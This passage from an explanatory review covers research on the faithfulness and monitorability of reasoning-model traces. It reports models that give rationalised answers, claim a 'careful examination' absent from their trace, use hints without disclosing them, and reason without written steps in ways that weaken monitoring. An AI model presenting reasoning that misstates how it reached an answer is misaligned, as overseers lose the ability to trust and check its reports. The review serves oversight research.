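Few people would call an Argentine salt flat "south of" an Indian river, so the question itself might be at fault. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 2,650 pairs of places that had nearly the same longitude (for questions about latitude) or nearly the same latitude (for questions about longitude). The main findings held in six models. Allowing models to answer "N/A" slightly reduced the flagged share for most of them but did not eliminate it.

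These are some of the results from the main test:

| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on only 0.04% of pairs in the paired test, yet it disclosed only a quarter of the hints it used in the hint experiment. Much of this gap arises because the two rates have different denominators. The hint experiment counts only cases where an outside influence changed the answer, while the paired test counts all pairs, including the great majority where the model knows the facts. The 0.04% rate shows that this kind of inconsistency is rare, but it doesn't show that the model would disclose a bias if it had one.

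The lowest rates are also too small to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their final dataset is still ambiguous. That would be nearly 100 pairs, compared with about 18 flagged for R1 and 2 for Claude with thinking. An earlier version of the study, with a weaker filter for ambiguity, reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. The figures for models like GPT-4o-mini are much more reliable.

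Claude's rate of unfaithful pairs was low partly because it sometimes didn't answer. With 1,024 tokens of thinking, it failed to give a clear yes or no at least once in ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%. Slightly more pairs were then unfaithful, because on some questions Claude invented reasons for an answer it had previously declined to give.

A flagged pair shows that something besides the stated argument is affecting the answer, but not what it is. Differences in recall could explain the pairs in which only the facts changed, such as when a model gave the same film two different release dates. Among models with at least 30 flagged pairs, a median of 52% were of this kind. In a median of 18%, the model cited the same facts both times and changed only its argument, which recall can't explain. Even then, the new wording may have prompted a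 different argument without the model having leaned towards an answer beforehand.

### Illogical shortcuts in mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for missing reasons in hard mathematics, using 215 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition. They left out problems with easily guessed answers, such as yes or no, and kept only the responses that reached the correct answer. One model picked out the steps the written argument depended on, and another answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step. The researchers then read every response the software flagged.

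One problem is to find all positive integers n for which there are positive integers a, b and c such that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. In non-thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 2 + 12 = 14, and 14 is not four times a square. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n of 2 or more. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination. One failed attempt doesn't rule out solutions with other values of a and b, or for larger n.

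An attentive reader can find this gap in a single trace, but the trace can't show what made the model answer n = 1. The model may have remembered the answer. To test this, the researchers used the 2024 exam, held after the models' training data ended, and still confirmed 14 of 17 flagged cases, so memory isn't the whole explanation. The model may also have guessed, since n = 1 is a natural guess after one small case fails.

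Models with thinking took shortcuts less often than their counterparts without it, by 17.1 percentage points, or 18.7 when a stronger model did the judging. Shortcuts also tended to recur on particular problems. Of the new responses generated for problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with 18.8% normally.

The argument for calling these steps unfaithful is that, if the trace were faithful, the answer would rest on an inference that the same model classifies as illogical in a separate conversation. But a model can make a bad inference while solving a problem and still identify it as bad when asked about that step specifically, so some shortcuts may be accurate records of bad reasoning. This explanation does not cover the "careful examination", because the work it describes appears nowhere in the trace.

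### Why omitting an easy hint may say little about hard tasks

A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything about it, because it can copy the letter in a single pass through its layers. METR based its reply to the hint experiments on this point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025). METR accepts that readers can't take everything in a trace at face value, but asks whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. It suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, rather than as a story about how the model thinks.

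METR tested this by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise have answered. It found that when a model needed its trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

Suppose the remark in the pens problem is now "my teacher's answer was nine more than twice the number of days in March". A model that can't work this out in a single pass has to write something like "31 × 2 = 62, and 62 + 9 = 71". It might never mention the teacher, but a reader would see a calculation about March in a problem about pens.

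*Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes the same argument more generally. If hard tasks require written steps, as the first section described, complicated misbehaviour should show up in the trace even if simple influences don't. Anthropic also acknowledges as a limitation that its tasks were not hard enough to require a written trace.

Anthropic found that disclosure was lower on harder questions, but this doesn't contradict METR's finding. Disclosure depends on how much reasoning a model needs to use the influence, and the hints on harder questions were just as easy to copy. For the same reason, the training experiment doesn't refute METR's finding. Training made Claude rely more on its trace for mathematics and code, but Claude could still use the test hints without a trace.

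METR's reply is convincing for complicated plans but much less so for simple biases. A model that ranks 40 job applicants may need to write pages of comparisons, yet a preference for certain surnames could skew every comparison without appearing in the trace. Making the task harder wouldn't reveal that preference, so an auditor would have to swap the names and rerun the ranking. The leaning towards "no" in the paired questions seems to be a similar bias.

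### As models need fewer written steps

The boundary between easy and hard influences depends on how much a model can work out without writing, and that has changed quickly. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Forecasters using data up to April 2026 predicted that the horizon without written steps could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. When they tested GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026, they estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*). The estimate is rough, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in their test.

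Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar figure for mathematics. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Models the Institute had tested earlier were limited to problems of about 6 minutes. A model like Astra could use the clue about March as easily as "my teacher got 71".

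OpenAI, quoted in The Stack, found that Astra's traces are also often shorter and "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs", and that more of them are empty or nearly so. OpenAI linked the change to Astra's ability to do tasks without verbalising them, and said it was confident that the new architecture was not the cause.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, looks at where such changes come from. It tracks two abilities as stand-ins for monitorability. One is how well a model reasons without a trace, which improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of real text:

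perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each actual next token)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, so if OpenAI is right, ordinary progress makes traces less necessary. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation and calls on all leading developers to publish their figures. A correlation across successive models can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of everything else that improved.

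The other ability is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace contains. In March 2026, OpenAI found this reassuringly low: leading models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both raise it, according to the November study. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect but concludes that as models become more capable, they will become harder to monitor through their traces.

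In AISI's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the institute's pre-release tests of new models to track the properties that make models monitorable. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Most of these results describe what models can do, not what they usually do. A model that could solve a 40-minute problem without writing may still write out its work, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that traces omitting a hint were longer. A long trace gives a monitor more evidence on a demanding task, but a long argument for a copied answer adds no information about where the answer came from. These trends affect prompt comparisons less, because an auditor can establish that the teacher's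 remark changed the answer by counting how often the model answers 71, even if every trace is empty.

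## What human readers miss and misread

An auditor can't compare prompts with and without the teacher's remark until someone suspects the remark, and such suspicions often come from reading traces. The argument for reading as a way to discover failures has four premises:

1. The failure leaves a sign in the text.
2. Readers notice the sign.
3. They interpret it correctly.
4. The traces they read include at least one case.

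Readers need all four conditions to hold only once to discover a failure. If they find no sign of the failure in a batch of traces, concluding that the model doesn't have it is much harder to justify, because all four conditions have to hold reliably.

### Does the failure show in the text?

Readers can easily see some failures, such as an invented error. Others may leave no sign in the trace, such as the influence of the teacher's remark or an answer the model had reached before writing the first line. A few, such as the one in Gemini's arguments about the Ajay River, can be detected only by comparing two traces.

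*Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives an example where the text offers only a faint sign of which step matters. While working on a competition geometry problem, a model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup." Later it wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." The researchers resampled the rest of the trace from before and after each step. The earlier step made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. The later one, which exposed a sign error in the position of one point, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

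The researchers call the two steps indistinguishable from the text alone. That is a little too strong, since the later step names a specific suspect and a careful reader might well have picked it. But the broader result is similar. Only about 2% of the steps in a small Qwen model's traces were consequential by this measure, and the researchers asked four language models to identify them by reading. The best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allows. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% on traces that ended in a right one. People may be better at this than models, but the text seems to contain limited information about which steps mattered.

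### Do readers notice it?

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how well people find errors when a model presents its reasoning in different formats. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and general-knowledge problems in six formats, and kept 27 that it got right in all six. They then altered some of the traces by planting one error in each, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Fifty participants looked for errors in a mixture of correct and altered traces, and later chose their favourite format.

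| Format | Favourite of | False alarms on correct traces | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| One trace chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

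The plan was the most popular format, but participants found errors in it much less often than in a plain trace. Users' preferences are therefore a poor guide to whether a tool that reorganises traces helps them find mistakes.

The false-alarm rates are less informative than they look because each participant judged only one trace per format, so 7.7% and 20.8% could be as few as 2 people out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The differences in locating errors are too large to dismiss as the result of a small sample, although some planted errors may have been easier to spot than others.

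The 95.5% for plain traces is also close to a best case, because those traces averaged only about four steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that the traces of a small Qwen model in thinking mode run to hundreds of steps, and sometimes more than a thousand. At 250 words a minute, a 7,500-word trace takes half an hour to read, and 100 of them take 50 hours.

Long traces are also unpleasant to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of trace, both as training data for other models and as text for people to read. Training on DeepSeek-R1's raw traces produced the most accurate models, but people rated those traces the least comprehensible and the most frustrating. Readers whom Chen and colleagues interviewed before building ReasonDiag complained of overload and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions where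 a trace corrected itself or branched, which is where fake self-refinement occurs.

### Do they interpret it correctly?

Working out what a step did is a different skill from finding a false statement. Eighty people took a test of this skill, using traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school arithmetic problems. The researchers first measured how leaving out an earlier step changed a later one, and built 50 questions from the results. Each question showed a trace up to a highlighted target step and offered four earlier steps, only one of which would have significantly changed the target step if left out. As a hint, participants saw how the target step would have begun without that earlier step.

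Participants picked the crucial step 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best of them scored 48%. A technical background didn't help, and neither did spending longer on a question.

Pooling the answers helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same step, and that choice was right about 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%), or on ten questions. Guessing would get about six of the 25 right on average, and would get ten or more right about 7% of the time. An auditor therefore can't assume that a causal claim is right because several readers agree on it.

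Participants were right 37.8% of the time on R1's traces but did worse than guessing on Qwen's, at 20.9%. On Qwen's traces, the steps that looked important tended to be the wrong ones.

School arithmetic may make this test unusually hard. A model often has several routes to a simple result, so it might redo a calculation that looks essential, while a passing remark might change what it writes next. Participants probably looked for the step from which the target follows logically, as they would when reading an argument, but this was a poor way to predict what these models would write. The test also covers only a step's effect on a later step, so it doesn't show how well people judge effects on the final answer.

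People don't agree much about which steps matter, either. Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for more than two readers. Alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats. It was 0.30 for plain traces, where participants had located almost every planted error.

### Traces that persuade

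Readers also have to decide whether to believe the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the questions themselves, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw one of five kinds of supporting text and earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

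| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Separate explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the paper's data, full traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct. Full traces seem to have helped people a little, but not to catch mistakes, which is what an auditor needs to do.

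The arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, the best result in the table. But only about 100 wrong answers were judged in each group, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Readers judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful. When they said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they said it had not helped, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct.

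In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, in which 559 people answered ten logic questions in the style of the American law school admission test with help from an AI. The AI alone got five right. Participants then estimated their own scores.

| Shown to participants | Actual score | Estimated score | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
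| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Full trace, then the answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |

People who saw full traces did worse than the others but thought they had done about as well. In every group, participants overestimated their scores by well over a point, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores.

It is less clear that the full traces themselves lowered performance. The group that saw them used gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5, which doesn't expose its raw reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues chose questions on which the two models scored equally, so the gap can't be due to one model giving better answers, but it might be due to the style of gpt-oss-20b's traces. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer, and the other groups did not. Comparing the summary group with the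 answer-only group is cleaner because both used GPT-5. The summaries raised trust without improving scores.

None of these participants were trained auditors looking for a defined pattern, and someone with a rubric and the correct answer would probably do better. But auditors looking for unknown failures often have neither, which puts them in much the same position as these participants.

### How many traces are enough?

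The last premise is a matter of arithmetic. If a pattern occurs in a fraction r of a model's traces, the chance that a random sample of n traces contains at least one case is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a pattern occurs in 1 trace in 1,000, a sample of 100 traces has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of including at least one case. An auditor would need to read about 3,000 traces to raise that chance to 95%. At half an hour per trace, that would take 1,500 hours.

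By the same formula, if the true rate were 3%, an auditor would still see no cases in 100 traces about 5% of the time, so 100 clean traces don't rule out a rate of about 3%. At that rate, a model that answers a million questions a day would show the pattern about 30,000 times a day. More generally, after n clean traces the rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n.

These figures assume that readers catch every case. If only a share v of cases leave a sign in the text, and readers notice a share d of those signs, the rate they detect falls from r to r × v × d. Suppose a pattern occurs in 1% of traces, half of the cases are visible, and readers notice half of those. The chance of finding one in 100 traces drops from 63% to 22%, and a sample of 100 with no detected cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%.

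The traces also have to be independent. If 100 traces come from ten attempts at each of ten problems, and whether a failure occurs depends on the problem, the sample may be little better than a sample of ten traces.

Auditors are more likely to find a rare pattern if they choose where to look. If every case of the 1-in-1,000 pattern falls within the longest 5% of traces, the rate there is 1 in 50, and a random sample of 100 of those traces has an 87% chance of including a case. This works only if the auditor guesses correctly where the pattern occurs, which is difficult for a failure nobody has seen yet.

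### The case against reading traces as thoughts

A more basic objection is that the words in a trace may not mean what they seem to mean. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that researchers should stop treating traces as thoughts and use the neutral term "intermediate tokens" instead. Phrases like "hmm" and "aha" make a trace resemble human scratch work, but this doesn't show that they serve the same purpose as they would for a person. Training typically rewards only the answer, so nothing guarantees that the trace is sound. Kambhampati and colleagues also warn that making traces look more human creates false confidence, especially among users who can't check the answer.

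Kambhampati and colleagues draw their main evidence from experiments that changed the traces used to train models. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), researchers at the same laboratory trained models to write out the log of a search algorithm before giving a plan. A program can check every entry in such a log, which isn't possible for ordinary prose. The validity of a log was only loosely related to the validity of the plan that followed it. The researchers then trained other models on noisy or irrelevant traces, and some of these did as well as models trained on correct traces, or better. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a similar result for factual questions, where training on incorrect traces paired with right answers worked better than training on correct traces.

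*Style over Substance* reports a related finding about distillation. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, analysed 17,000 successful traces and identified four kinds of "pivot", which are phrases that mark a change of direction:

- noticing a mistake ("Wait")
- checking ("Let me check")
- trying something else ("What if")
- pulling results together ("Now I see how")

They then asked GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to write traces in this style. Finally, they trained three smaller models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on about 18,000 traces from either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1.

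The imitation traces worked nearly as well as R1's and sometimes equally well. Training on either set more than tripled an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024. Models improved even when trained on imitation traces that the researchers had altered to reach a wrong answer. Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns.

The main comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because GPT-4o's traces contained more than style. The researchers discarded traces that reached a wrong answer, and they prompted GPT-4o to test its intermediate results and consider alternatives. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can also contain many sound steps. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn useful habits from traces with wrong conclusions. A model can also acquire the style of careful checking by copying it, so that style gives auditors only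 weak evidence that the model checked its work carefully.

In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati has since compared writing a trace to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they help bring up something useful. On this view, which Kambhampati calls a working hypothesis, the trace makes a good answer more likely without recording how the model found it.

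### Replies

The swapped-trace experiments changed the models' training data, which limits what the results show about a model that has already been trained. A model trained only on irrelevant traces can't learn to use relevant ones. Its success shows that a model can succeed without meaningful traces, but a model trained on meaningful ones may still depend on their content.

To find out, researchers have to change the trace of a finished model. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three large models, and across 45,000 samples the hints reliably changed the models' answers. This doesn't show that ordinary steps have the same influence. But Jia and Mu's altered steps, which were closer to ordinary ones, often led to wrong answers on hard tasks. If the words only helped the model recall what it had already learned, changing a number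 in them should rarely matter that much.

The same paper also supports part of Kambhampati and colleagues' case, because the models generally didn't acknowledge the inserted text's influence when asked about it. A trace can therefore affect the answer even though the model's later explanation is unreliable.

Kambhampati and colleagues defend their use of search logs by comparing them to fruit flies, which biologists study because they are simple. If a training method can't teach a model to write meaningful logs, they argue, it can't teach one to write meaningful prose. The comparison is weak because a model trained only on search logs can learn what the entries mean only from those logs, whereas a large language model has already trained on extensive text in which "12 × 7 =" is usually followed by "84".

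They also cite as evidence an experiment in which researchers removed random entries from correct logs and the model improved. They say removing entries destroys the log's meaning, but the remaining entries can still be accurate, as they would be in the pens trace if someone deleted line 5.

They also argue that a model's "aha moment" differs from a person's. When a person says "aha", something has changed in their mind, but when a model writes it, the next pass differs only because the input contains one more token. That is true of any token, including the "84" that the next line of the pens trace uses. A token matters to the extent that it changes what follows, which researchers can measure.

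*Beyond Semantics* claims only that intermediate tokens don't have to have an interpretable meaning, not that they never can. This is a more modest claim than the debate around the paper suggests. The paper still advises against relying on these tokens for safety monitoring until there is more than circumstantial evidence that they correspond to the model's internal computations.

That standard is stricter than monitoring requires. METR's experiments with difficult clues showed that a trace can contain recognisable signs that a model used a clue, whether or not the text counts as a thought. Developers can measure how often such signs appear when a model misbehaves, but they have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

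### Reading compared with automatic discovery

The best reason to keep reading traces, despite the problems described above, is that readers can notice things that nobody has yet defined a metric for. Readers first noticed the refusals that Dubois and colleagues later built a detector for.

Readers are also good at noticing what is missing. They can spot that Claude's "careful examination of the constraints" never appeared in its trace or, if they know the original test, that o4-mini's riddle about lily pads wasn't new. Software can catch such cases once somebody has described them, but the cases have no distinctive wording to search for.

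Automatic methods can cover far more text than human readers and can start without first defining what to look for. Clustering software turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar passages getting similar lists, then sorts the passages into groups for people to inspect and name. Other methods learn features from the text of a trace or from the reasoning model's activations. Features are regularities that help a model predict something or reconstruct its input.

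| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Oddities nobody has defined, missing work, mistakes that require subject knowledge | Rare cases, small differences in rates, causes outside the text |
| Clustering | Common patterns across thousands of traces | Rare cases, and differences between passages with similar wording |
| Learned features | Faint regularities, including some that appear only in activations | Patterns unrelated to what the method learned to predict or reconstruct |

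Clustering can miss fake self-refinement because it groups passages with similar text. "Let me check: 12 × 7 = 84" and "Let me check: 70 + 14 = 84" would probably end up in the same group, but under the earlier rubric the first is a repeated derivation and the second is an independent check. A person who reads a few passages from the group could see the difference in seconds.

Counting can also reveal differences that readers can't see in any single trace. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) analysed ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. Among attempts at the same question, shorter traces and traces with a smaller share of reviewing were more often correct. Someone who read one long, careful trace could easily conclude the opposite, as could someone who looked only at Lippmann and Yang's data, where models wrote longer traces and became more accurate after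 training. The two results are compatible because the first compares attempts by the same model at the same question, while the second compares models before and after training.

Resampling can reveal patterns that even a large group of readers would miss. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a small Qwen model read 100 accounts of personal conflicts and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of its traces without a hint, but in only 15% with a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, because the model was usually committed to the suggested answer from the start. The traces with a hint could still look like ordinary deliberation.

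Learned features can also mislead. When the trained models in the same paper flagged the top 0.5% of steps as consequential, more than half of the flags were correct in traces with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 29% in traces with right answers. The researchers suspect that part of the difference comes from a shortcut, since the consequential step in a wrong trace is often the line that states the final answer. An auditor could quickly check for this by reading a sample of the flagged steps.

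DeepSeek's "aha moment" shows that finding a pattern in reasoning traces and interpreting it require different methods. The researchers correctly noticed that R1-Zero had begun to write "wait" more often, but nobody could have learned from its traces alone that the habit came mostly from training data.

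## Turning a finding into a fix

Once an auditor has found a fault in a model's traces, a developer still has to work out what to change. Transluce's repair of InterCode was easy in this respect, because the agents lacked some software packages and someone could add them. Fake self-refinement has no such obvious cause. The path from observation to remedy has six stages:

1. Describe the pattern. A reader notices that a model writes "Wait, let me check" after a wrong answer and then gives the same answer again.
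2. Define it so that people can count it. The rate is the share of rechecks of wrong work that the earlier rubric labels fake.
3. Test whether it matters. The auditor plants errors and sees whether the model's checks recover from them.
4. Propose a cause, in a form that could turn out to be false.
5. Intervene on that cause.
6. Audit again on fresh traces, using the same rubric and readers who don't know which model has the fix.

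Suppose an auditor finds 1,000 rechecks, of which 900 follow correct work and 100 follow incorrect work, and 60 of those 100 are fake. The auditor has found two problems. Most of the 900 use tokens and change nothing, while the 60 fake rechecks present mistakes as confirmed. A developer can remove many of the 900 without removing any of the 60, so it matters which problem a proposed fix is meant to solve.

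### Looking for a cause

Fake self-refinement may arise because models learn from traces that contain hardly any real corrections. To test this, Kang and colleagues collected about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a trace that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. They then fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on five mixtures of these traces, with the share of correcting traces ranging from zero to 100%.

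The mixture made no difference. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% in the Llama model and between 3.6% and 4.6% in the Qwen model, with no trend in either. So a shortage of examples is probably not the cause. It may matter that the mistakes in these traces were Qwen3-8B's, because learning to fix another model's mistakes may not teach a model to recognise its own.

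Deleting rechecks from the training data isn't a safe fix either. Kang and colleagues also trained models on six versions of the traces, cut off at the first through sixth candidate answers, with the same number of training tokens each time. Models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and the models' own rechecks for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra text shows a model more ways to solve a problem. If so, rechecks that do nothing in the trace where they appear can still be useful for training.

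Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, look for causes in a much simpler setting. They trained small transformers from scratch on two million chains like this one:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. The middle expression is the reasoning step. In some training examples the researchers replaced its first number, here 18, with a random one but kept the right answer. In others they corrupted a number in the question. The model could therefore learn to predict the answer either by doing the one subtraction in the written step or by working out the whole question and ignoring the step.

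To test whether the model's answer depended on the written step, researchers changed the number in the step and checked whether the answer changed too. When few training examples had corrupted steps, the answer followed the altered step, so the model was using its written reasoning to produce the answer. Above a certain level of corruption, the answer quickly stopped depending on the step, though the model still wrote it.

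Models kept using the step even at noise levels where they would have predicted the answers slightly better by ignoring it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since getting the answer from the step takes one operation and getting it from the question takes two. They tested this by using questions that needed three operations, and the models then tolerated more corrupted steps before they stopped using the steps. This fits the finding that written steps matter more on tasks that are hard for the model.

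The amount of training also mattered. When 1% of questions and 10% of steps were corrupted, the same model first relied on the step and later ignored it. In between, it spread its prediction almost evenly over all 97 numbers whenever the question and the step conflicted. Wang and colleagues call this implicit self-verification. The name overstates the behavior, because the model's prediction reflects the conflict but does not resolve it.

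They also argue that shortcuts make reasoning less faithful, but the evidence for this is weak. They treat a *lower* rate of unchanged answers as a sign that the model skips the step, but their own definition implies the opposite. The test also doesn't suit some of the shortcuts. If the step is "d × 0", the answer is 0 whatever d is, so changing d wouldn't change even a perfectly faithful model's answer.

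The main result suggests that training on traces selected only for their right answers might teach a model to write steps it doesn't use. Developers often select traces this way, and the resulting collection can include wrong steps followed by right answers, much like the corrupted chains. But Wang and colleagues used tiny networks with a single reasoning step and did not test reinforcement learning. A developer could check the idea by fine-tuning one copy of a model on traces with verified steps and another on traces selected only by their answers, then altering steps in each copy's reasoning to see whether its answers change.

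### Stopping early

The easiest way to prevent needless rechecks is to stop the model before it writes them. Kang and colleagues do this with two small classifiers. One predicts from the question whether the trace is likely to contain a correction. The other checks each sentence for a candidate answer as the model writes it. If the first classifier predicts no correction, the software ends the trace at the first candidate answer. Otherwise, it ends the trace at the third.

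On five sets of mathematics problems, this cut Qwen3-8B's output by 24.5%, from 15,125 tokens to 11,414, and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8%. Always stopping at the first candidate cut output by 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Developers can adjust the classifiers' thresholds to lose less accuracy while cutting fewer tokens, such as one point of accuracy for a 12% cut.

The 2.9-point loss in accuracy means about 19% more wrong answers. On MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.0%, errors rose by more than half.

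Some of the loss may come from the detector rather than the missing rechecks. Across the eight models Kang and colleagues tested, the text after the first candidate answer added at most 3.5 points of accuracy on average, yet stopping at the first detected candidate lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 3.8 points. The detector may have mistaken some intermediate results for answers.

Boppana and colleagues use their probe instead. When its confidence in one option passes a threshold, the software stops the trace and takes the probe's prediction as the answer. In their abstract, they report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The body of the paper gives different figures for DeepSeek-R1. A threshold of 95% saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and a threshold of 80% saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. In both cases the probe kept 97% of the original accuracy, so a model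 that scores 90% would drop to about 87%.

The savings are much larger than Kang and colleagues', mainly because many of these questions need little reasoning. The method needs access to the model's activations, and this version works only when the answer is one of a few fixed options. The method can also cut off reasoning just before the model corrects its answer. In the earlier Python example, exiting at 90% confidence would have returned the wrong answer.

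### Suppressing rechecks, and rewriting them away

Stopping at the first answer does not remove rechecks that come before it. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) target these rechecks in *Self-Verification Dilemma* and try to leave changes of approach alone. They used GPT-5 to label the reflections in several models' traces and found that about 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed earlier work.

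The method uses a store of about 10,000 past rechecks by the same model, each labeled by whether it corrected anything. When a small classifier detects that the model is starting a recheck, the software finds the 30 most similar cases in the store. If more than 80% of them were unnecessary, it inserts a sentence such as "This result does not require further checking". The wording matters, since in one example the weaker phrase "No need to check" set off a loop in which the model kept trying to recheck.

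The paper's headline saving of "up to 20.3%" comes from suppressing every recheck, not from this selective method. It was measured with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The selective method saved at most 16.8% on any dataset and averaged 8% to 9% across the three models. Average accuracy stayed about the same, changing by between −0.9 and +0.6 points. Suppressing every recheck saved 11% to 13% on average but lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, which suggests that choosing which checks to skip helps.

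This fix shortens the trace but makes it a little less truthful, because the inserted sentence states that a result needs no checking when nobody has checked it. Anyone who reads the trace later, including an auditor, will see what looks like a confident judgement by the model, although software wrote it on the basis of 30 other cases. A developer who uses this method should at least mark the inserted text.

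A model can also learn to write shorter traces. In *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement*, Yao, Huang and colleagues add an editing stage to reinforcement learning. The model first makes half of its attempts at a question. If they are all correct, it rewrites those traces to be more organised, coherent and accurate, and answers again from the rewritten versions. If these answers are also correct, the rewritten attempts get the reward and the originals get nothing. On questions where any attempt fails, training rewards correct answers as usual.

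Qwen3-8B's traces became 46% shorter on a mixture of mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge, although the editing instruction contains no request for brevity. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 78.8%. The smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, produced traces that were 35% shorter, and its accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The rewriting covers only questions the model already answers reliably, so it puts little pressure on the model to change the reasoning that hard questions need.

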